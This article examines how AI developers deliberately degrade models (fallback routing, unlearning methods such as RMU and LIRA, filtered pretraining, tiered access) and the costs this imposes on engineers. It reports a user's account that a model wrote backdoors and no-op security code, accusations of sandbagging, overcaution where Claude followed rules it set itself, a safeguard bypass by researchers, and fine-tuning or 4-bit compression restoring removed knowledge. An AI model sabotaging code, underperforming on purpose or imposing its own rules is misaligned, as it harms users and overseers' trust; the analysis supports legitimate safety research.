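# Safety costs of deliberately degraded AI models in high-stakes engineering work

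## What it means to degrade a model on purpose

Large language models write and repair software, and the strongest can also find and exploit faults in it. Developers withhold some of this ability to stop customers from using a model to mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. They remove knowledge from a finished model, leave skills out of its training, send suspicious requests to a weaker model, deliberately give less useful answers, or offer the strongest version only to vetted customers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of GPT, both do some of these things. These measures also affect people doing ordinary engineering. Critics say this makes engineers' work less reliable and leaves faults in systems that other people depend on. The developers reply that the misuse they prevent would be worse.

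A programmer who posts on the forum Hacker News as espeed reported listing, over some months, 27 places where Claude Opus 4.8 had written a backdoor or turned security-critical code into a "no-op", code that runs and does nothing. A newer and stronger model, Claude Fable 5, found more, and espeed asked it to fix them. On every prompt, the system switched to Opus 4.8, the model that had reportedly done the damage, with a notice that safety measures had flagged something in the session. This is one user's story, and espeed admits that Fable 5 may make the same mistakes, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the general pattern. It lists as a drawback of a new safeguard that it flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

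### The definition and its neighbours

Deliberate degradation means any step by which a developer knowingly makes a model less useful to a user in order to prevent misuse. It causes trouble for honest users because much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, an engineer patching a security hole has to find it, work out how someone could exploit it, and check that the patch works. An attacker also has to do the first two.

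The developer usually tells the two people apart with a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted area. A legitimate request that a classifier flags as dangerous is a false positive. Some false positives are mistakes, but others come from the developer's choice to flag some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band of probably harmless requests is called the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic knew that some repairs like espeed's would go to a weaker model as a result, which is enough to count as "knowingly" even though nobody there made that decision about espeed's repair in particular.

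Read literally, the definition would also include refusals, since they leave the user with no answer at all. It makes sense to treat them separately because an engineer who gets no answer knows it and can look elsewhere, whereas an engineer who gets a worse answer may build on it. A refusal can leave an old fault unrepaired, but it cannot introduce a new one. In practice, the same flag can lead to a refusal or a worse answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a survey of independent tests of Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, while the API (the interface other software uses to call a model) refused them outright unless the customer had switched on a retry with the older model.

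Quality also drops for reasons unrelated to misuse. Early in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse (Fortune, 2026). In February, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that the answers had become slower and felt different, switched on the logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was replying instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The post, *Ask HN* (2026), gives no cause. The switch was cost-cutting if OpenAI was short of computing power that day, but deliberate degradation if a classifier had flagged the session. The log entry might look the same in both cases, which makes users' complaints hard to use as evidence.

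A model is sandbagging when it hides its own ability, failing at a task it can do because of something it picked up in training. The developer neither ordered this nor wants it. In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, particularly AI research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, carries a denial from Edwin Arbus of Anthropic, who attributed some of the incidents to overcaution, saying that on long tasks Claude stuck too rigidly to rules it had made for itself. In the same report Drew Breunig, a software founder, warns that questioning a model about its motives proves nothing, since it will nearly always apologise, even when it made the right choice. Overcaution of this kind is a training fault rather than sandbagging or deliberate degradation, though the distinction may not matter to an engineer whose code it spoils.

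### Five kinds

Developers have five ways of degrading a model on purpose, and they differ a good deal in what the user can notice.

| Kind | What the developer does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed (unlearning) | Changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills | No notice. The model does badly in the affected area, and the user cannot tell this from ordinary weakness |
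| Skill left out of training | Withholds the data or the exercises from which the model would have learned the skill | No notice, unless the developer mentions the omission in its documents |
| Flagged request passed to a weaker model (fallback) | Has a less capable model answer in place of the one the user chose | In Anthropic's apps, a notice and a label naming the model that answered; through the API, a refusal until the customer sets up the fallback |
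| Answer weakened silently (silent degradation) | Lowers the quality of an answer without telling the user | A normal-looking answer under the name of the chosen model |
| Access by tier (tiered access) | Gives approved users a stronger or less restricted model than the general public gets | For the public, the lesser model and sometimes an application form; for approved users, the better one |

A visible switch at least lets the engineer know to double-check the work. The Fable 5 notice, which OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces from a Reddit post, states that a flag "sometimes happens with safe, normal" use. The engineer may still not know what caused the flag because, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed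 can trigger them. Silent degradation gives the engineer no signal to check the work again. Anthropic tried it on some AI-research requests in June 2026 and withdrew it within days, as Willison (2026) recorded in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

Only unlearning and omitted training have to change the model itself. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The public version therefore combines fallback with tiered access. The underlying model is no weaker, as it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* also pointed out. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that access and behaviour depend on which organisation and project the company has approved, so even two engineers who type the same model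 name may not get the same help.

A developer can therefore loosen a fallback far more quickly than it can teach a model a missing skill. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic describes its safeguards as no weaker than before. Figures on how much the fallback hindered users in June or July are already out of date.

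### Worse than what?

Whether a measure makes a model worse depends on the baseline, and there are at least three: the same model without its safeguards, the model the user had last year, and the best tool available if the new model were not released. Let $G$ be the guarded model's success rate at some task, and let $U$, $O$ and $N$ be the success rates of the three baselines, in that order. The degradation is then $U-G$, $O-G$ or $N-G$, and these can differ in sign as well as in size.

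On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step tasks, the size of the loss depends on the comparison. In the figures that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself, where Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. This is a loss of roughly five points compared with an unguarded Fable 5, although the diverted tasks were different ones, and no visible loss compared with Opus 4.8. A user who would otherwise have bought the rival GPT-5.5 was slightly better off doing so, because GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% over the whole test and Fable 5 scored 22.0% with diversions included.

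Averages can also hide the loss. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Those are not engineering questions, but Vals also reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions, a figure more relevant to a security engineer than the average.

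Anthropic uses more than one of these baselines, and for setting safeguards it uses the older model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 as in line with those models' gains over Opus 4.8, and flagged security requests go to Opus 4.8. The aim is to withhold what the newer models add. Measured against Opus 4.8, a fallback therefore takes almost nothing away from the engineer. It still interrupts the work, and the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. It may also do subtler harm if a team has cut down its own checking because it had come to trust the stronger model.

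Anthropic defends the safeguards by comparing them with not releasing the model at all. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it accepted the extra false positives "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". This claim has some support, since Anthropic did keep models of this class from the public between April and June 2026, and its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that better guardrails made the release comfortable. Still, Anthropic chose this comparison itself, and outsiders cannot check whether a narrower safety margin was possible. The 55% cut in November suggests that narrower safeguards became feasible within five months, but it does not show whether they were feasible in June.

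Engineers' losses and the misuse prevented have to be measured against the same baseline. If a critic measures engineers' losses against the unguarded model, the misuse prevented is everything attackers would have done with that model, which may be a great deal. If the developer answers that engineers lose nothing compared with no release, it has to accept that the safeguards also prevent nothing by that comparison, because attackers would not have had the model.

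The same symmetry holds for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. People usually ask about the uplift to attackers, but defenders get uplift too. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same ones. Blocking Fable 5 from work on vulnerabilities like these therefore takes very little from attackers, and very little from defenders as long as a weaker model does answer. The dispute is about harder vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find or fix.

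Whether the fallback left espeed worse off depends almost entirely on the baseline. It took away a repair that might have worked if espeed had been using an unguarded Fable 5. But compared with the month before Fable 5 came out, espeed had the same Opus 4.8 and a longer list of known faults, because Fable 5 had found some before the switching began.

### A skill never trained, a model never released

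Every model lacks some skills, but a missing skill counts as deliberate degradation only if the developer intended the model to lack it. A developer that leaves out a body of data because it is expensive has made an ordinary product decision. If it leaves out the same data so that the model cannot write attack code, it has degraded the model on purpose, even though the two models might be identical. Outsiders have to take the developer's word for the motive. They also cannot measure the loss, because there is no fully trained version to compare the model with.

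Fable 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic acknowledges that it held back the model's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Arbus, in the exchange that 凤凰网 relayed, said that this affects capability but does not covertly sabotage anyone's work. That is a fair answer to the charge of sabotage, but knowingly lowering capability still meets most of the definition above. It is less clear that the purpose fits. If the aim is to slow AI research no matter who does it, it is hard to call that preventing misuse. However, when Anthropic defended its earlier limit on such research, it told Fortune that the limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". That is a misuse reason, so the case fits the definition, though only narrowly.

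A model withheld from everyone is better treated as the no-release baseline than as a sixth kind of degradation, because it has no users whose service could get worse. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public, no engineer's existing tools got worse. But Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, so this was a very restrictive form of tiered access. By June, Anthropic had extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*.

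The suspension later in June was a different case, because Anthropic was complying with a government order rather than weakening its product to prevent misuse. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone until the controls ended. Engineers lost more in those weeks than they had under any fallback.

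### Engineering work where a weaker answer matters

In much engineering work, a weaker answer wastes an afternoon of someone's time. The stakes are higher when one fault affects many systems, when there is no time to check the answer, or when nobody can undo the result.

Shared infrastructure shows most clearly how far a fault can reach. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects in October 2026. Some were protections that had silently stopped working, and some led to fixes in OpenSSH, the program administrators worldwide use to log in to their servers. A fault or a botched repair in such a program affects every machine that runs it.

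Incident responders, who find and stop intrusions in progress, have little time. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends ChatGPT for sifting suspicious log excerpts and incident timelines. The log of an attack is full of the attacker's own commands, so a classifier might mistake it for an attack.

The same difficulty is clearer in security repair. Willison (2026) argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that exploitable holes are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix, and nobody can ask for a fix without describing the hole.

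Control software runs equipment such as pumps, breakers and brakes, so its errors have physical effects that restoring a backup cannot undo. Ordinary programming also has irreversible steps. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

Much of this work is in C, C++ and Rust, which give programmers direct control of memory. Developers in those languages appear to be among the worst affected by Fable 5's false positives, according to it-daily. The word "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, was reportedly among the words that set off the filter. These are users' reports, not a measured rate. If they are representative, the false positives are concentrated in the work where a mistake does the most harm.

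### The argument against degradation

Critics of these measures seldom set their case out in full, but it comes to this:

1. Deliberate degradation lowers the reliability of legitimate engineering work.
2. Lower reliability puts defects into production systems, or leaves existing ones there.
3. The misuse that the measure prevents is worth less than that harm.

Therefore the measure does net harm.

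The first premise is a comparison, and espeed's 27 entries do not establish it because nobody made the same count for Fable 5. A weaker model may also do well on the task at hand, as the older models did with Amazon's vulnerabilities.

The second premise is about how a poor answer causes harm. Reviewers and tests catch many errors, so the harm comes from escaped defects, which are faults that pass review and testing and reach a system in use. When a fault is already in the system, the harm comes from the delay in fixing it, which either a refusal or a bad repair can cause.

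The developers reply mainly to the third premise. Explaining its biology safeguards, Anthropic granted that they block legitimate work but said it accepts this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". If that is right, even a small chance of such misuse could outweigh many ordinary bugs, and a critic who proved only the first two premises would have shown that the measure does harm, but not that it is a mistake. The answer may also differ among the five kinds. Tiered access might be justified even if silent degradation is not, because it lets approved defenders keep the strong model while withholding it from strangers.

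## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is the easiest of the five kinds of deliberate degradation to measure, because a researcher can give a model the same test before and after the change. The difference between the two scores is the loss compared with an unguarded model, $U-G$. Such tests show that removing knowledge of cyberattacks can also remove knowledge that defenders use. Nearly all of them use multiple-choice questions and small models whose weights anyone can download, so it is less clear what the results mean for people repairing real software.

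### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning starts with a trained model, whereas filtering removes unwanted material from the data before training. Training a new model for every change would cost too much, so researchers briefly train the existing one further to alter its weights. They need two collections of text: a forget set with examples of what the model should lose, such as instructions for breaking into a program, and a retain set with examples of what it should keep.

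The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses only the forget set. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts this text worse, but nothing limits the damage to other subjects. Most methods therefore also train the model to keep its original behaviour on the retain set. This protects a skill only if the retain set contains that skill or something close to it, so a developer who picks a poor retain set can do a lot of harm without noticing.

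### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers still compare new methods against. When text is about a forbidden subject, RMU scrambles the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes to the next layer. It leaves the activations for other text alone.

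The procedure starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that the training will change. The researchers choose a layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays the same throughout. They then run passages from the forget set through the changing copy and compute

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right].$$

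Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at token $t in the copy being trained, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which has no meaning. The formula gives the average squared distance between the model's activations and this vector. As training reduces the distance, the layers above receive increasingly similar noise for every token of the forbidden text.

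Passages from the retain set go through both copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

This is the average squared distance between the changed activations and the original ones, so it grows whenever the training disturbs harmless text. The training minimises the two together,

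$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more protection to the retain set. Li and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model, and changed the weights in only three layers. An earlier version, CUT, had steered the activations in a chosen "novice-like" direction. The team found that the direction hardly mattered. What did the work was the sheer size of the new activations, which the later layers could not process.

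The forget set for cybersecurity came from a search of GitHub, where programmers share code. Some search terms plainly concern attacks, such as "binary exploitation" and "evading detection". Others name tools and methods that engineers use to find faults in their own products: "fuzzing" (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it crashes), "dynamic analysis" (watching a program as it runs) and "JTAG" (a standard port for testing and debugging circuit boards). A language model then kept only the passages it rated at least nine out of ten for detail about attacks, but a good fuzzing tutorial is much the same whether the reader wants to fix the crash or exploit it.

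The team had also collected a retain set about ordinary computing, with passages on databases, operating systems and systems programming. They used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the material to be removed. Related text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. The drawback was that nothing in the retain set showed the model how attack skills differ from ordinary security knowledge.

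### The results from 2024

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Li and colleagues used MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to check what else the model had lost. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

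| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security | MMLU, college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

This was a large advance at the time. Three older methods that the team tried on Zephyr lowered the average MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and removed much less of the hazardous knowledge. RMU also resisted one automated attack. The attack extracted a forbidden answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but it produced only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. However, fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) restored the knowledge, so RMU offers little protection once an attacker has the weights.

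The computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. Li and colleagues reported this openly, described the knowledge RMU had removed as introductory, and warned that unlearning in this field "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They proposed giving approved users the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The Center for AI Safety's web page for the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave a more favorable account, saying that CUT left accuracy on MMLU "nearly untouched".

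Scores on college computer science hardly changed, and Mixtral's rose. With 100 questions in the subject, differences of a few points could be chance. So the damage was worst close to the forget set and did not extend to computing in general, and a programmer who never deals with security might not have noticed it.

### How an average hides the loss

The summary and the computer security scores are both accurate, because a broad average can barely register a loss in one subject. If $w_i$ is the share of questions that come from subject $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change in that subject's score, the change in the average is

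$$\Delta A=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i.$$

Computer security accounts for 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, a share of about 0.0071. Zephyr's score in the subject fell by 20 points, which lowered its MMLU average by $0.0071\times 20$, or 0.14 points. Weighting every subject equally, instead of every question, raises this to 0.35 points. Either way, it is a small part of a one-point fall that already looks harmless. Getting every security question wrong would by itself have lowered the average by less than half a point.

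An engineer needs an average that weights each subject by how often they ask about it. Suppose that 40% of a team's questions to the model are about security and that its scores in other subjects have not changed. The 20-point fall then lowers the team's overall score by 8 points, and the 38-point fall on Yi-34B lowers it by about 15. Exam questions are a crude stand-in for the team's real work, but the same arithmetic applies to any test. A developer who reports only a broad average has not ruled out a serious loss in one branch of engineering.

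The same thing can happen outside security. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove law from Zephyr while trying to keep jurisprudence, the theory of law. Accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while the MMLU average fell by only 4.1 points. Removing physics did less harm to mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.6% to 29.2%. The loss in a related subject evidently depends on how much it shares with the one removed.

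### Why the damage spreads

A model does not store each fact separately. Sondej and Yang (2025) demonstrated this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* by making a small model forget that the capital of France is Paris. To make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", the model could lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting an answer after "is". Training weakens all of these at once because they all contribute to the answer. By their measure, which compares the weight changes that two facts would cause, unlearning Paris also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The effect on unrelated facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, was around a tenth as strong.

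The harmful and harmless uses of dual-use skills are particularly hard to separate. Ronchetti (2026) gives three reasons in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. Harmful and harmless tasks use the same vocabulary, down to the names of low-level system calls. The early and middle layers of a model handle words and general concepts, and the difference in purpose becomes clear mainly in later layers. A network also stores more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

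Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how much a model's hazardous skill overlaps with its general abilities. They compared the model's activations on hazardous prompts with those on matched harmless ones, and took the main directions in which the two differed as the hazardous skill. They then calculated how far those directions lay within the directions that general tasks use. Their three models scored between about 0.19 and 0.32, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (general tasks use every direction the hazardous skill uses).

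With an overlap of this size, developers can in principle remove most, but not all, of the hazardous skill without affecting general abilities. The figure probably understates the problem for security engineers, because it compares hazardous prompts with general tasks rather than with defensive security work, which should be closer to the hazardous prompts.

### How far it spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how damage changes with distance from the forget set, the text a model is made to unlearn. They sorted Wikipedia passages by meaning into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods. After each run, they tested the model on the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics.

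The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. After gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity was 5.2 times its old value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other text about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same with both models and all three methods, but the size of the effect varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold, while the two gentler methods never raised it above 1.65 times its old value on either model. The gentler methods also caused less forgetting, which explains part of the difference.

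Higher perplexity need not mean more wrong answers, so Su and colleagues also gave Llama a quiz on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. This is less reassuring than the computer science scores from 2024, because the damage spread to other topics. But the quiz covered only gradient ascent, which doesn't use a retain set to limit the damage, and a more careful developer should do less harm to distant subjects.

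A developer could also predict, before any unlearning, which knowledge it is likely to damage. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to do this from the texts alone. The best explained between 53% and 87% of the variation on topics held out of training, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. The most useful predictor was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the text at risk. The strength of the result is uncertain, because the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for one method in one place and 0.59 for the same method on Llama in another. The study did not include RMU or any code. Still, a developer could check how close a forget set is in meaning to manuals for firmware debugging or memory-safe programming, and reject it if it is too close.

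### Do newer methods avoid the damage?

RMU's losses date from 2024, and researchers have since worked on reducing them. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a typical diagnosis, that RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, even where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that removes more hazardous knowledge than RMU from Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B while scoring slightly higher on MMLU.

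*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) provides the best evidence for the reply because it directly tests harmless computing, the subject closest to the knowledge being removed. Its method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a request for forbidden knowledge as though it were an ordinary one. On Gemma 2 9B, LIRA reduced accuracy on the offensive cybersecurity questions by 21.2%, with no measurable loss on harmless computing questions or MMLU. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

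RMU also did well in Easley and Farquhar's experiments, reducing Gemma's accuracy on the forbidden questions by 24.0%, again with no measurable loss on the harmless ones. The heavy losses of 2024 may therefore have come as much from the choice of texts and test questions as from RMU itself. Easley and Farquhar had cleaned up the security texts and turned them into questions and answers. Their harmless questions were about general computing, which RMU had left mostly intact in 2024 too, so they were an easier test than questions about introductory computer security would have been.

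When asked about removed material, a model treated with RMU sometimes produces nonsense that no engineer would rely on. LIRA keeps the model's answers fluent, which makes it more pleasant to use but makes wrong answers harder to spot.

Das and Roy limit the damage by changing less of the model. They swap activations between hazardous and harmless prompts to find which parts of the network produce the hazardous answers. They then alter only those parts, in directions that matter little for general tasks. On Qwen3-8B, their method, LOCUS, lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent lowered WMDP accuracy about as much but kept 87.4% of general performance.

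Their results also show how much general performance is lost in removing a little more dangerous knowledge. Changing 1% of the weights brought WMDP accuracy to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general performance. Changing 5% lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points, while general performance fell to 91.8%. A developer who stopped early would spare users most of the harm. But the general performance score combines five broad tests, none of them in programming, so a high score could hide a large loss in one field, as the MMLU average did.

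Sondej and Yang's method targets the shared representations. Before each change to the weights, it finds the patterns that appear across many of the texts and removes them from the calculation, on the assumption that common patterns are not specific to the dangerous fact. They report 30 times less disruption than earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The factor of 30 comes from the limits they set, because they stopped their own method once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% but allowed the older methods a 3% rise. The comparison is still fair, because the older methods removed almost nothing when held to 0.1%.

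They also found that damaging a model's general ability added little lasting protection. When they retrained the models on related facts, as an attacker might, the forgetting achieved with almost no disruption survived, but most of the further forgetting, which came with more disruption, did not. They argue that the attacker's training repairs the shared representations, which restores the dangerous facts. If this holds more widely, a developer gains little by accepting heavy collateral damage, at least against attackers who can retrain the model. But they have so far applied the method to only a few hundred facts, and they expect real protection to require removing orders of magnitude more.

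Ronchetti's method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, is designed to separate attack knowledge from defence knowledge. It runs harmless security and science questions through a model, records the directions their activations occupy, and allows changes to the weights only outside those directions. If the columns of $V$ are the main harmless directions, the method multiplies every weight change $\Delta W$ by $I-VV^{\top}$. For an activation $h$ that lies wholly within those directions, $(I-VV^{\top})h=0$, so the change has no effect on it. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only the directions found using the sample of harmless questions.

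The results vary greatly from model to model. Qwen3.5-4B became much less willing to answer harmful questions, and its MMLU score fell by only about one point. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions also hardly fell, from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse and still held the knowledge. Granite-4.2-3B's cybersecurity score fell more, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In those runs the protected directions covered 95% of the variation in the harmless activations. When Ronchetti raised this to 99%, Granite's MMLU score recovered to 43.3%, but its cybersecurity score rose to 33.3%.

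Granite's scores also show a weakness in how researchers check for damage to a model. Ronchetti's "boundary accuracy" is the share of harmless dual-use questions that a model answers rather than refuses, whether or not the answers are right. Granite scored 99.8% on it after losing 20 points on MMLU. An engineer who relied on this measure would conclude that the model was undamaged, even though it had lost much of its general knowledge.

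The newer work shows that developers can remove hazardous knowledge with much less damage to broad test scores than they could in 2024. There is weaker evidence that they can avoid damaging the skills closest to an attack. LIRA's result on general computing questions is encouraging, but the Granite result shows that careful geometry does not always help.

### Compression to 4 bits

Companies and hobbyists often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and fit it on smaller machines. 4-bit compression rounds each of the model's weights to one of 16 levels. A study presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 found that this could restore up to 83% of the knowledge that unlearning had removed. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why. In Llama-3.1-8B, the levels are at least about 0.00084 apart, but a typical unlearning method changes each of billions of weights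 by around 0.000001, so nearly every weight rounds to the same level as it would have without unlearning.

In the team's tests, compression partly reversed the effect of the methods that had lowered the model's accuracy on biology questions. Accuracy recovered by up to five points according to the abstract and by six to seven according to the introduction. Other methods appeared to withstand compression, but mostly because they had removed so little, 1.6 points on average. When the team applied those methods more strongly, the hazardous score and MMLU both fell to the level of guessing, with MMLU between 20.0% and 29.5%. The team's own method, which makes larger changes to about 3% of the weights, kept its effect after compression and left MMLU within three points of the original.

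Rounding a model's weights to compress it should undo the collateral damage for the same reason that it undoes the forgetting, although compression also reduces accuracy somewhat. A developer who tests the full model but releases a compressed one could therefore publish figures that overstate both the losses to engineers and the protection gained by removing the knowledge.

### From exam questions to engineering work

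A multiple-choice question tests whether a model recognises a fact, but an engineer fixing a security hole needs the model to read unfamiliar code, work out the likely fault, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and test it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP may miss dangers that appear only in longer, end-to-end tests. It may also miss losses to honest users that appear only in such tests.

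Of these teams, Easley and Farquhar came closest to testing code. In a separate experiment, they removed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The model's ability to predict harmless code hardly changed. This is encouraging for their general approach, but removing a backdoor is not the same as removing knowledge of cyberattacks. When they removed that knowledge, they tested the model on questions and answers.

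A small loss of accuracy could matter more in long tasks. If a repair takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the repair about 61% of the time. If unlearning lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the figure falls to 36%. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Real coding agents run tests, read error messages and try again, and they can look up a forgotten fact in the documentation. A strong agent might lose less ability than its exam scores suggest. But if unlearning has also removed the information needed to recognize a problem, the agent might not look it up.

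The evidence is also limited by the models tested. Most of the recent experiments used models with three to nine billion weights, and even the largest in the 2024 tests, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, are far less capable than the systems engineers now use. A stronger model might separate knowledge of attack from knowledge of defence more cleanly, which would help unlearning. Or it might work out forgotten facts from what remains, which would make unlearning both less harmful and less protective.

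Unlearning therefore gives the critic's first premise real but narrow support. RMU made three models markedly worse at introductory computer security, which a security engineer needs to know. This does not show that the engineer's patches would be worse, or that bad patches would get past reviewers and tests. A direct test would give a strong coding model the same real vulnerabilities to repair before and after unlearning, and count how many patches from each version fix the vulnerability without breaking the program.

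## Leaving dangerous skills out of training

Attackers who can retrain a model can often recover what unlearning removed. A developer can make this harder by never teaching the model the dangerous material. It can filter that material out of the training text, or leave the text alone but give the model no practice at the dangerous skill. Researchers have tested filtering mainly on small models and with biology and medicine. Anthropic tried withholding practice on a much larger scale by keeping security exercises out of the training of Claude Opus 5, but the model still found software vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5.

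### Filtering the text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A developer can filter that collection before pretraining by running a classifier over it and discarding whatever the classifier flags.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on the full collection and others on a version filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. A filter based on keywords such as "pathogen" passed about 91% of the documents, and a small language model could then review the rest. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining collection.

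The unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right, only slightly better than the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore also tested the models without showing them the four options together, and on that test the filtered models did no better than chance. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat texts, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

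O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, high-school and college biology, or the other MMLU subjects they checked. But they excluded virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with WMDP, and these are the subjects where biologists doing legitimate work could lose the most useful knowledge. None of the tests involved programming.

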